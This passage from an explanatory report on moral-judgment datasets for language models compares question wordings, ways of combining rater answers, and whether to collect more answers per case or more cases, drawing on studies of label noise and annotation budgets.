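| Rater group 3 | How acceptable was it? (1–7) | Was it wrong? (yes / no) | How wrong was it? (1–7) |

Every case gets answers in all three formats, and every group uses all three, so no format ends up with only the strict raters. Without this balance, Dana's case might get seven answers in a harsh format and three in a mild one, and she would look worse than someone whose case got the opposite mix.

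Raters have to change scales twice, and someone who has spent ten minutes giving high numbers to bad acts may forget that a high number now means "acceptable". Keeping each format in one block with its own instructions reduces the number of switches. Builders can avoid switching by giving each rater only one format, as Kern and colleagues did, but then they need more raters so that differences between people aren't mistaken for differences between formats.

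The alternative is to ask each person about a case in several formats, which saves time because they read the case only once. Suppose reading takes 20 seconds and each answer takes 5. Suppose also that, of the 1.2 variance from raters and chance, 0.7 comes from people's lasting views of a case and 0.5 from how they happen to answer at that moment.

| Design with two formats | Rater time per case | Reliability |
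|---|---|---|
| 10 people, one answer each | 250 seconds | 0.79 |
| 5 people, both formats | 150 seconds | 0.75 |
| 8 people, both formats | 240 seconds | 0.79 |

For the same number of answers, rotation is better because it brings in more people. For the same amount of time, the two designs are about equal. But the calculation assumes that people judge afresh the second time. Priya may choose her rating to fit the "yes" she gave a minute earlier. If the momentary part of each person's judgment is identical both times, eight people answering twice give a reliability of only 0.77.

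The order of the questions can also change the answers. Kern and colleagues describe earlier research in which raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. Half the raters should therefore see the questions in one order and half in the other.

Asking the same people both questions lets a dataset builder identify and count those who answer yes to both, which rotating the questions between groups does not. If 60% of one group call Dana's act wrong and 60% of another call it permissible, at least 20% of people probably believe both, but the builder can't tell who they are or whether the true share is much higher. A sensible compromise is to rotate formats for most of the dataset and ask a smaller group of raters every question.

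### Combining the answers

The easiest answers to combine are ratings on scales of equal length that run in opposite directions. If one question asks how wrong an act was and another asks how acceptable it was, both from 1 to 7, the builder can reverse-score the acceptability rating by subtracting it from 8, then average the two. This cancels a rater's habit of picking high numbers whatever the question. Someone who gives Dana a 5 on both scales ends up with 5 and 3, which average to 4, the midpoint of the scale.

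But perhaps that person meant both answers. People don't always treat logical opposites as opposites. Malle points out that "not permitted" and "forbidden" are equivalent in formal logic, yet survey respondents are more willing to say that something shouldn't be allowed than that it should be forbidden.

Standardizing makes it possible to combine ratings from scales of different lengths. For each format, the builder subtracts the average rating over all cases from each rating and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose cases average 3.0 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 30 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20. If Dana's case gets 4.5 on the first scale and 40 on the second, its standardized scores are 1.0 and 0.5, which average to a combined score of 0.75.

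This removes the overall harshness of each format, if the formats covered the same or similar cases. But the scores also no longer show where people draw the line between right and wrong. A score of 0.75 means that people judge Dana more harshly than the average case in the dataset. If most of the other cases describe harmless behaviour, people may still think she did nothing wrong.

A statistical model can keep that line. It gives each case a severity θ and each format one or more cut-points, the levels of severity at which people move from one answer to the next. If people's impressions vary around θ with a standard deviation of 1, the share who say "wrong" is

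Φ(θ − c),

where c is the cut-point for "wrong" and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion using the normal curve. A seven-point scale has six cut-points. A choice between two cases needs none, because it depends only on the difference between their severities. All three kinds of answer can therefore contribute to the same estimate of θ, as long as the formats have enough cases in common.

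In Malle's trolley figures, 49% call switching wrong and 35% call it impermissible, so the cut-point for "impermissible" is 0.36 standard deviations higher than the cut-point for "wrong". If 60% of people say that Dana did something wrong, the same cut-points imply that only 46% would call her act impermissible. One dataset would label the act "wrong" and another would label it "permissible", even though the people surveyed for both saw it as equally serious.

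The builder can instead keep the answers separate. The dataset stores the exact question and scale with each set of answers, and the developer gives the model the question as well as the case. The model can then learn that 60% of people judge Dana's act wrong and 46% judge it impermissible. But each question gets fewer answers, so its percentages are less precise.

The questions are worth storing even if the builder also publishes a combined score. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers struggle to compare datasets because the instructions behind them are missing or inconsistent. In one review they cite, a third of the language datasets labeled for negation had no guidelines.

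### When two wordings ask different questions

Whether an act is "wrong" and whether it is "not permissible" may be different questions. This is the main objection to the discussion so far, which treats formats as imperfect ways of asking the same thing. If 60% of people say an act is wrong and 20% say it is impermissible, a combined label of 40% doesn't accurately represent either judgment.

Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya tested this in *Within your rights* with selfish choices that people seem entitled to make. In one example, a plane passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. In another, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday, knowing that the noise will probably wake his neighbours. In an experiment, 318 people rated such choices 8 points closer to "wrong" and 13 points closer to "permissible" than the average of all ratings, on 100-point scales.

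These averages don't prove that many individuals held both views. The same pattern would appear if half the participants found the passenger wrong and slightly out of bounds while the other half found him blameless and fully within his rights. But Murray and colleagues also looked at what predicted each verdict. People who thought someone had a right to act as he did rated the act as more permissible, but this belief had no clear link to how wrong they rated it. In a further experiment, people who saw an act as something a bad person would do rated it as more wrong, but not as clearly less permissible.

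This is good evidence that people consider different things when they apply the different words, but the analyses held people's other verdicts on the act constant. A right could make an act seem less wrong by first making it seem permissible, and an analysis that controls for permissibility would miss that effect.

Malle suggests that earlier studies found so little difference between these words because they asked about completed acts and asked for ratings, both of which encouraged people to treat the two questions alike. Murray and colleagues also asked for ratings of completed acts and still found a difference, so they attribute the earlier results to the choice of cases. Their participants didn't separate badness from permissibility on sacrificial dilemmas, where someone who considers the sacrifice wrong usually considers it forbidden too. If Murray and colleagues are right, the two words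 are nearly interchangeable in a dataset about assault and theft but not in one about rude passengers and noisy neighbours.

In Dana's case, someone who thinks the money still belongs to the shop will probably say that keeping it is both wrong and impermissible. Someone who thinks nobody can demand a forty-minute round trip over ten dollars may call it a little shabby but allowed.

A low correlation between two formats doesn't settle whether they ask different questions. In the variance example, scores from unlimited raters in two formats would correlate at 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. Meaningless quirks of wording could produce that figure, and so could a real difference between two moral concepts. Builders can distinguish them by checking whether the gap between the answers follows a pattern:

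- Under the cut-point model, people may be slower to say "impermissible" than "wrong", but both words should put the cases in the same order. With the trolley cut-points, a case that 80% call wrong should be impermissible to about 68%, and one that 20% call wrong to about 11%. If the early mower scores higher than Dana on "wrong" but clearly lower on "impermissible", a single scale can't describe both.
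- A real difference should follow some feature of the cases. *It’s not right but it’s permitted* (2017) reports that changing whether an act was legal affected ratings for every moral term tested, but affected judgments of impermissibility most.
- The difference should also survive a change of scale. A builder can ask about "wrong" and "permissible" on both a yes/no scale and a seven-point scale, following Campbell and Fiske. If the two versions of "wrong" correlate at 0.85 across cases, while "wrong" and "impermissible" correlate at only 0.60 on the same scale, the words are probably asking different things. If both correlations are about 0.85, averaging is fairly safe.

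Few builders seem to run such checks. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects, and none reported testing whether their labels were too closely related to something they weren't meant to measure.

If the questions do differ, the choice between them should depend on how the label will be used. When Dana asks a chatbot whether she has to take the money back, she is asking about an obligation. A developer who trained the chatbot on answers to "Was it wrong?" might teach it to tell her that she must, even though many of the people who said "yes" meant only that returning the money would be more decent.

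### What happens to the trained model

Kern and colleagues also tested whether the layout of the questions affects a model trained on the answers. They trained BERT, an early language model, separately on the answers from each of the five versions, ten times per version, and tested the models on held-out tweets. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of offensive tweets and the share of inoffensive tweets that a model labels correctly.

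On offensive language, the single-screen version produced the weakest model, which scored 0.772 on the combined answers from all versions, while the other four scored 0.792–0.802. The models' individual verdicts differed more than their scores did. On the agreement scale from 0 to 1, the single-screen model agreed with the others at 0.68–0.75, while the other four agreed with each other at 0.86–0.90. On hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704, and no version stood out in this way.

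The models did no better on test answers that people gave in the same format as the training data than on answers in other formats. Some of the differences between versions may come from the raters rather than the layout, because each version had its own group of about 180 raters. Repeating the training ten times averages out chance in training but not in the choice of raters.

Bansal and colleagues found that the test format affected which scoring model performed better. They trained one scoring model on ratings of chatbot replies and another on choices between replies, with GPT-3.5-Turbo supplying both kinds of judgment. Each scoring model then picked the best of 64 replies from a small chatbot, and people judged the selected replies against those of a stronger system. When people chose the better reply directly, the choice-trained model's selections raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2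 percentage points, and the ratings-trained model's raised it by 5.3. When people instead rated each reply from 1 to 7, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained model.

The choice-trained model learned from 46,500 judgments and the other model from only 24,600, which may explain some of the choice-trained model's lead. The difference in training data doesn't explain why the lead disappeared when people switched to ratings. A developer who tested in only one format would have concluded either that direct choices make much better training data or that the format makes no difference.

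Both experiments used older, small models, and neither was about moral verdicts. Reiter and colleagues had newer models label Kern and colleagues' tweets, but they did not train any models on those labels and left that test to future research. The format of a moral dataset therefore probably affects the models trained on it, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### What another format costs

A new question takes time to write and test, but the builder can use it for every case. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cases with ten answers each. If every answer takes 25 seconds and raters earn $12 an hour, the answers cost about $830. If writing and piloting a second question costs another $800, rotating it among the raters would raise reliability from 0.70 to 0.79. Spending the $800 on twice as many raters in the original format would raise it to only 0.74. With 10,000 cases, the second question would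 still cost $800, while doubling the raters would cost about $8,300.

With ten raters per case, adding a second format beats doubling the raters only if the case-by-format variance is above 0.12. If a pilot shows that it's closer to 0.05, hiring more raters and keeping one format is the better choice. Each added format helps less than the one before. With ten raters, a third format raises reliability from 0.79 to 0.82, a fourth to 0.84 and a fifth to 0.85, so two or three are usually enough.

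Rotation adds little rater time beyond the extra instructions, but asking each person several questions adds more. In Kern and colleagues' study, people who saw both questions on one screen clicked through up to 50 screens, while the others clicked through up to 100. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design because it takes less effort, and they suggest that tiredness may have worsened some of the later answers in the longer versions.

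Rewriting the cases themselves is much more expensive, because the work grows with the size of the dataset. At five minutes per case and $30 an hour, a second description of all 1,000 cases costs $2,500, three times as much as the answers. Somebody also has to check that each new description leaves the moral question unchanged. For example, "pockets the shop's money" may suggest that Dana noticed the mistake at the till. It makes more sense to rewrite a random sample of 100 or 200 cases first, measure how much the answers change, and rewrite the rest only if the effect is large.

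## More answers per case or more cases in training data

Anyone building training data on a fixed budget has to decide whether the model will improve more from extra answers per case, which make each label more reliable, or from more cases. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results, and most used tasks with no moral content.

### The price of a reliable label

The *cost per reliable label* is what a builder pays for enough answers to bring one label to a chosen accuracy. Suppose an answer costs ten cents, raters make independent errors and the chosen accuracy is 90%. By the majority-vote formula, the prices are:

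| Rater accuracy | Answers needed | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | $0.10 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $0.50 |
| 0.7 | 9 | $0.90 |
| 0.6 | about 40 | about $4 |
| 0.55 | about 160 | about $16 |

The builder can save money by stopping once the remaining answers can't change the majority, for instance when five of a possible nine agree. At p = 0.7, this takes 6.9 answers on average, which cost 69 cents.

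For 90 cents, the builder could instead ask a rater one question about each of nine cases. At p = 0.7, about six of the nine labels would be right, but nobody would know which ones. A model can often learn from such labels anyway. Suppose the training data include Dana, a diner whose waiter forgot to charge for a drink, and a passenger who got too much change from a ticket machine. If the model represents these cases as similar, training moves it towards the verdict that most of their labels share, like a majority vote taken across cases instead of within one.

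### The budget equation

If a case costs c to find or write, an answer costs a, and the builder collects k answers on each of N cases, then

cost = N × (c + k·a).

The best k is easiest to work out when the goal is to estimate an average, such as how harshly people judge small dishonest gains in general. Let V<sub>b</sub> be the variance between cases, which is how much they really differ, and V<sub>w</sub> the variance among answers to the same case. The error variance of the average is (V<sub>b</sub> + V<sub>w</sub>/k)/N. A budget B pays for B/(c + k·a) cases, so the error variance becomes

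(V<sub>b</sub> + V<sub>w</sub>/k) × (c + k·a) / B.

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on k. One is V<sub>b</sub>·a·k, which grows as k rises, and the other is V<sub>w</sub>·c/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √( (c/a) × (V<sub>w</sub>/V<sub>b</sub>) ).

If cases are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one answer per case. If a case costs twenty times as much as an answer and the variances are equal, the formula gives √20, or about 4.5, and four and five answers per case give the same error variance. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since ten answers per case would make the error variance only 10% larger, though one would make it 40% larger.

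At the earlier prices for rewriting and judging cases, a case costs as much as 30 answers. If the variance within cases is 1.2 times the variance between them, the best number of answers per case, k, is 6.

Training a model is more complicated than estimating an average, because the model has to learn how verdicts depend on the details of a case. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and researchers have had to test the trade-off by experiment.

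### Conflicting results with artificial errors

Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known answers, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, and simulated raters who were each correct with probability p. They used the simulated raters' answers to train decision trees, which sort examples through a series of questions about their features.

When p was 0.6 and a case cost three times as much as an answer, buying five answers per case produced more accurate trees than spending the same money on single answers on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the twelfth, majority labels from five answers tied with single answers. Repeated labeling sometimes worked better even when cases were free. With 100 mushrooms to start and p = 0.6, collecting more answers about the same mushrooms improved the tree more than collecting single answers about new ones. With 50 mushrooms to start and p = 0.8, single answers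 about new mushrooms improved it more. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) extended the study with a different measure of performance and reached similar conclusions.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) argued in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* that one answer per case is often better than several. In their example, a model learns from noisy labels which people are senior citizens. If the model can only choose one age threshold, a few wrong labels hardly move it, and more examples help the model find the right age. If the model can divide ages into any number of ranges, it may create a special range for each mislabeled person. Flexible models therefore gain more from clean labels.

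Their simulations supported this. With 500 answers at p = 0.75, decision trees did better with repeated answers, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, did best with single ones. With larger budgets, single answers became better for decision trees too, once the budget reached about 60,000 answers at p = 0.75 but only about 4,000 at p = 0.55. At 0.55, a vote among three or five raters is barely more accurate than one rater, so repeated answers add little.

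Lin and colleagues also added artificial errors to 12 real datasets. At p = 0.55, repetition improved logistic regression on only five of them, all with at least 100 features. With decision trees, repetition nearly always helped, as Sheng and colleagues had found. But the trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so the repeated answers partly made up for a poor choice of model.

*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) presents a way to estimate raters' accuracy when each case has only one answer. The Dawid–Skene method can't do this, because it compares raters with one another. Khetan and colleagues train a model on the raw answers and compare each rater's answers with the model's predictions. They then give more weight to raters who often match the predictions, and train the model again. Their theoretical limit on the model's error is lowest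 with one answer per case if cases are free and p is at least 0.825.

In their experiments, single answers gave better results even when the answers were much less accurate. In one, 100 simulated raters labeled 50,000 images, choosing from ten categories. A fifth of the raters were always right and the rest guessed, so only 28% of answers were correct. With the total number of answers fixed, the new method worked best with one answer per image, whereas a standard method improved as the number per image rose from one to five. Single answers also gave better results with real crowd workers' labels of objects in photographs.

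### Results with real answers

Artificial errors are usually random, while people make more mistakes on confusing cases. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used real people's answers to compare 12,000 cases with one answer each to 4,000 cases with three. They trained three text models, the largest with 750 million parameters, on four tasks. The task closest to a moral judgment was deciding whether a statement is offensive. The table gives the average score across models.

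| Task | 12,000 cases, one answer each | 4,000 cases, majority of three | 12,000 cases, best available labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive statements | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

Training on one answer per case worked better than training on the majority of three answers for a third as many cases, on every task and with every model. On offensive statements, better labels for all 12,000 cases raised the score by only half a point, while cutting the number of cases by two thirds lowered it by about 1.6 points. Using a sixth of the labeling budget to recheck 1,000 randomly chosen cases also made one of the models slightly worse on all four tasks.

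The advantage of single answers isn't always this large. Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, trained models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. On average, training on 15,000 images marked by one radiologist each gave the same score as training on 5,000 images marked by three. With historical documents, 1,922 pages marked once gave a slightly higher score than 966 pages marked twice (42.7 against 41.1). The choice of annotators also mattered. Leaving out the largest of four groups removed 38% of the marks but produced a better model than leaving out any of the smaller groups.

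*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) also found that covering more cases worked better, here for models that search text. With the number of labels fixed, labeling one relevant passage for every query gave better top results than labeling several passages for fewer queries. The comparison with moral labels is loose, because the extra labels added further correct passages instead of correcting mistakes.

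### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in noise, the cost of a case and the type of model. Noise and cost interact because a model needs more cases when labels are noisier. In the theoretical bound that Lin and colleagues use, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the accuracy of the labels. A case with a label of accuracy q is therefore worth about (2q − 1)² of a case with a perfect label, which is 0.16 at q = 0.7 and zero at q = 0.5.

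The table combines this rule with the budget equation. It shows how many perfectly labeled cases would be about as useful as the data a builder can buy for the price of 10,000 answers.

| Rater accuracy | Cost of a case, in answers | One answer per case | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 400 | 292 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 100 | 146 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 19 | 38 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,075 | 908 |
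| 0.7 | 3 | 400 | 538 | 568 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 76 | 140 | 182 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6,400 | 2,970 | 1,932 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1,600 | 1,485 | 1,208 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 305 | 387 | 386 |

By this rule, collecting one answer per case is always better when cases are free, partly because a majority vote loses information by giving 3–2 and 5–0 splits the same label. When a case costs as much as three answers, collecting several answers per case is better with noisy raters but worse with accurate ones. When a case costs as much as twenty answers, collecting several is always better.

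This fits Sheng and colleagues' main result, in which raters were very noisy and cases cost three times as much as answers. It also fits the results of Chen and colleagues and Khetan and colleagues, who treated cases as free. If a case in Chen and colleagues' experiment had cost as much as 20 answers, the budget for 12,000 single-answer cases would have covered nearly 11,000 cases with three answers each. Collecting three answers per case would then probably have worked better, but by half a point at most on offensive statements, because even the best available labels for all 12,000 cases added no more than that.

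The rule doesn't explain why repeated answers about the same 100 mushrooms beat single answers about new ones when mushrooms were free. It assumes that errors average out across similar cases, but a decision tree can instead build a separate branch around a wrong label. Language models are also flexible enough to memorise wrong labels, so Lin and colleagues' argument suggests that they too should benefit from repetition. In Chen and colleagues' experiment they didn't, probably because they had already learned from pretraining which texts are similar. They may lose this advantage if training continues too long. On one of the datasets in *REALM* (2026), language models trained on raw noisy labels got worse with more training. *REALM* proposes a method that learns each rater's reliability during training and gives unreliable raters little weight early on, so the model never memorises their answers.

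### A few cases with many answers

A dataset can have more answers for some cases than for others. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) compared two ways to distribute 150,000 answers about whether one sentence follows from another. One dataset had 150,000 cases with one answer each. The other had 145,000 cases with one answer each and 500 with ten each, and the model trained on the single-answer cases first.

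The mixed dataset raised accuracy, measured against the majority answer among 100 people, from 57.8% to 64.6%. It improved predictions of how people's answers split even more. The usual measure of distance between predicted and observed shares, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.57 to 0.22. Models trained only on single answers predicted near-unanimity where people disagreed.

Some of the gain may have come from the cases themselves, because the 500 cases with ten answers came from the same collection as the test cases, while the others came from an older training set. A simpler fix, making all the model's predictions less confident, also brought the predicted shares closer to people's answers, though less than training on the 500 cases did, and it made the model unsure about clear cases. In a small test with 1,000 answers in total, training on 500 cases with two answers each did about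 a percentage point better than training on 1,000 cases with one answer each.

These results suggest collecting many answers on at least a few hundred cases when the target is the spread of verdicts. When a case has only a few answers, the builder can average them into a soft label or give them to the model as separate examples. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), separate examples did slightly better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons where answers were sparse, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

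### Preference data

Developers usually collect one judgment for each pair of chatbot replies. The MultiPref dataset has four judgments for each of its 10,461 pairs, and *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair to imitate normal practice.

This makes sense when models write the replies, because new pairs then cost almost nothing. Pairs cost more when people write the replies. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites estimates of $0.67 for a human preference judgment and $0.50–1.00 for a written reply, so a pair that needs one written reply costs roughly one or two times as much as a judgment. By the rule in the table, at p = 0.8, single answers are still a little better if the pair costs the same as a judgment, and three answers are about as good as one if the pair costs twice as much.

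Adding pairs without checking them may achieve very little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), 12 million unchecked pairs added almost nothing to a scoring model's performance. After people and models checked and filtered the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found that preference data from models gave good results for little money, but adding more soon stopped helping. Human data needed more than ten times the budget to match or beat it on helpfulness, and didn't catch up on summarisation at any budget tested. Neither study compared more answers per pair with more pairs at the same cost, so they show that the quality of preference data matters, but not that repeated labeling is the best way to improve it.

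### Noise and cost in moral data

To apply any of this to moral cases, a builder needs an estimate of p. If two raters have the same accuracy on every yes/no case and make independent errors, they agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p above 0.5 gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose between actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, and pairs of them agreed about 65–69% of the time. This implies that p, the probability that a rater gives the target verdict, is about 0.77–0.81. The 88% agreement that Machidon and colleagues found on the more clear-cut ETHICS cases implies a p of about 0.94. Both estimates are too high if some cases are harder than others, and both assume that each case has a single target verdict that raters tend towards. Still, p for moral raters seems to be well above the 0.6 in Sheng and colleagues' main experiment,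 at which two raters would agree only 52% of the time.

A dataset with one answer per case can't be used to estimate how often answers to the same case agree. Someone building a dataset of 10,000 cases could collect a second answer on 500 of them. This would add 5% more answers and allow them to estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of about two percentage points.

The cost of a moral case depends on where it comes from. A Reddit post costs almost nothing, so at p = 0.8 the rule gives one answer per case. If a language model drafts the cases and an editor paid $30 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each one, a case costs about as much as three answers, and asking three raters is about 16% better than asking one. If a handwritten case costs as much as 30 answers, it makes sense to collect seven to nine, and even five are nearly twice as useful as one. Cheap drafts help only if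 they differ from one another, since a thousand versions of Dana's trip to the supermarket add very little coverage.

Dataset builders don't always follow this logic. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes two datasets with moral labels, one of tweets with 3.8 answers per tweet and one of Reddit comments with 3.4 per comment, although such posts are cheap to collect. The extra answers let researchers study disagreement, but for training alone, the money would probably have been better spent on labeling more posts.

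Multiple answers per case are more useful when there are many possible labels. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) gives the example of a tweet about a man's death. Harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral got two votes each, and authority and subversion got one each, so a single answer could have recorded any of the six.

When each case gets only one answer, it also matters more who judges which cases. If one strict rater judges all the cases about workplaces, a model may learn that people are stricter about work. Assigning cases at random prevents this, but works poorly if a few people do most of the judging, as with the tweets Ren and colleagues studied. Khetan and colleagues' method for estimating reliability from single answers may also underweight raters with a minority moral view, as the Dawid–Skene method does.

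### Rare kinds of case

Moral datasets need to cover unusual situations as well as common ones. Suppose one case in 2,000 is about whether to report a friend's crime. If a builder draws 10,000 cases at random and collects one answer on each, the dataset will contain about five such cases, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. If the builder instead collects five answers on each of 2,000 cases, the dataset will contain about one such case, with a 37% chance of containing none. From five different cases, the model can also learn whether the seriousness of the crime or the risk to the friend affects people's verdicts, which it can't learn from five answers about one case.

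Repeated labeling is more attractive when the builder writes rare cases on purpose, because each case costs more and there are few similar cases to outweigh a mistake in its label. At p = 0.8, the only case of its kind has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label from one rater, but a 6% chance from a majority vote of five.

### Errors shared across cases

Adding cases can correct some errors that adding raters can't. If a clumsy sentence misleads most people about Dana's case, the labels on other cases about small windfalls can outweigh the labels on hers when the model learns about such cases.

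Neither more answers per case nor more cases will help when most raters misjudge a whole kind of case. Suppose only 35% of raters give the correct verdict when a large company loses a little money. With one answer per case, 65% of the labels for such cases will be wrong. If each label is instead the majority verdict of five answers, 76% will be wrong. The model will learn the mistaken verdict from either dataset, and more cases of the same kind will reinforce it.

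Preference data can have a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers assume that people already have preferences, that the question captures them, and that combining answers recovers them. People may instead form a preference only when asked, or choose an answer without having one. If the wording biases many people in the same direction, a larger dataset will reproduce that bias more precisely. In such cases, a second question format, clearer descriptions or raters from a different background are a better use of money than more answers or cases of the same kind.

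## More answers per case or more cases in test data

A wrong label in training data can teach a model a wrong verdict, whereas a wrong label in test data only distorts the model's score. A builder who just wants to know which of two models is better can tolerate many wrong test labels, as long as they affect both models' scores alike.

Suppose a model gives the target verdict on a share a of yes/no cases, and the labels match the target with probability q. If the model's errors and the label errors are independent, the model matches the label on a share

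aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

of cases. The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong. With q = 0.7, a model that is right on 90% of cases scores 66%, and one that is right on 80% scores 62%. Both scores are much too low, but the better model still comes out ahead. The label errors have shrunk its lead from 10 points to 4, which is the true lead times (2q − 1).

### Comparing two models with single answers

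In *Don't Label Twice* (2024, revised in 2026), Dorner and Hardt asked how someone building a test set should divide a fixed number of answers among cases to find the better of two yes/no classifiers. The builder collects the same number of answers on every case, labels each case with the majority verdict and picks the classifier that matches more labels. They proved that, if the total number of answers is large enough and extra cases cost nothing, the builder is most likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one answer per case.

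Only the cases on which the two models give different verdicts affect the comparison, and each of these adds a point to one model's lead. With N cases, the better model's expected lead is proportional to N × (2q − 1), while chance variation in the lead grows only with √N. The better model's chance of winning therefore depends on

N × (2q − 1)²,

which is the figure used earlier for how many perfectly labeled cases a dataset is worth. The table shows what 12,000 answers buy when each rater has an accuracy of 0.7. The last column assumes that the models are right on 82% and 80% of cases and make independent errors.

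| Answers per case | Cases (N) | Label accuracy (q) | N × (2q − 1)² | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.70 | 1,920 | 94% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.78 | 1,290 | 90% |
| 5 | 2,400 | 0.84 | 1,090 | 88% |

This figure is more reliable for test data than for training data, because a model can't memorise wrong test labels. One answer per case beats three whenever rater accuracy is above 0.5. Collecting three answers per case leaves a third as many cases, and to make up for that, taking the majority answer would have to widen the better model's measured lead by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. It widens the lead by a factor of 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is rater accuracy, which is never more than 1.5.

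This argument compares upper limits on the chance of picking the wrong model, and one limit could be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt's proof avoids this problem by using Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong pick shrinks as cases are added. The proof covers only large budgets, so for small ones they calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and collecting one answer per case consistently did best.

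They suggest that repeated answers might be more competitive if the builder asked a third rater only when the first two disagreed. At p = 0.7, this takes an average of 2.42 answers per case and raises the figure for majority-of-three labels from 1,290 to 1,600, which is still below 1,920.

### When repeated answers are worth buying

As with training data, collecting one answer per case loses its advantage when cases are expensive. By the same rule, three answers per case are better than one when a case costs more than about 1 answer at p = 0.7, 1.7 answers at p = 0.8, or 7.4 answers at p = 0.94.

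Repeated answers can also help when label errors favour the worse model. Suppose two models disagree on 100 cases, and the target is the population's majority verdict. The better model is right on 60 contested cases, where a single rater gives the majority verdict 70% of the time. The worse model is right on 40 clear cases, where a single rater gives it 95% of the time. With one answer per case, the better model loses by about 44 to 56, and adding more cases of the same kinds only makes that result more certain. If each label is instead the majority of seven answers, the better model wins by about 52 to 48.

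Dorner and Hardt consider this kind of exception unusual. It could arise, for example, if the worse model had trained on part of the test set. It may be more common in moral tests, because one model might be stronger on contested cases and another on clear ones. The single-answer result may still be valid, since it measures how often a model agrees with a randomly chosen person, and by that standard the model that gets the clear cases right is better.

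A builder may also want to know a model's accuracy, not just its rank. If raters are right 70% of the time, a perfect model will score only 70% against single answers. The builder can correct for this by solving the first formula for a, but needs repeated answers on some cases to estimate the raters' accuracy. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several answers on a small sample anyway, before building the full test set, because this can reveal unclear instructions or unsuitable raters.

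### Rankings of translation systems

Collecting one answer per case also worked better in a study with graded scores and real raters. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators judged every translation of the 181 source documents. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

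In both language pairs, rating a given number of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Stability here means how often two simulated studies agreed, with every statistically significant difference between systems in one study pointing the same way in the other. The result fits the earlier budget equation, in which an average over free cases is most precise with one answer per case.

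Stability also depended on how the researchers assigned the work. In the English–German data, it roughly doubled when the same translator judged every system's version of a document, because a strict translator then lowered all the systems' scores together. A builder who asks people to rate chatbots' moral advice could likewise give each rater all the chatbots' replies to the same question.

The raters were trained professionals, and no translation had more than three ratings, so the results don't show what happens with dozens of answers from ordinary people.

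### Simulations that favour many answers

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion. They fitted statistical models to datasets of human ratings, including 107,620 online comments each rated for toxicity by five people, and used the statistical models to generate artificial answers. One simulated AI model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and another drew from a slightly distorted version of it. They then checked how many answers it took to find a statistically significant difference between the two, meaning one that would appear less than 5% of the time if the AI models were equally good.

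For many common metrics, five to ten answers per case weren't enough. With 1,000 cases, measuring the distance between people's average rating of a case and the model's required at least 25 answers per case. When the total number of answers was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per case could work better than spreading them over more cases.

Another metric counted the cases on which each model came closer to people's average rating. In the simulations, this metric benefited more from extra cases. A small random change in an average rating always changes each model's distance from it, but usually doesn't change which model is closer.

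*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical answers. It compared two metrics, accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is the share of cases where the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer, and total variation measures how far the model's spread of answers is from people's. The table shows the smallest budget needed to find a significant difference when the distortion was fairly large, with the best number of answers per case in brackets.

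| Simulated data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
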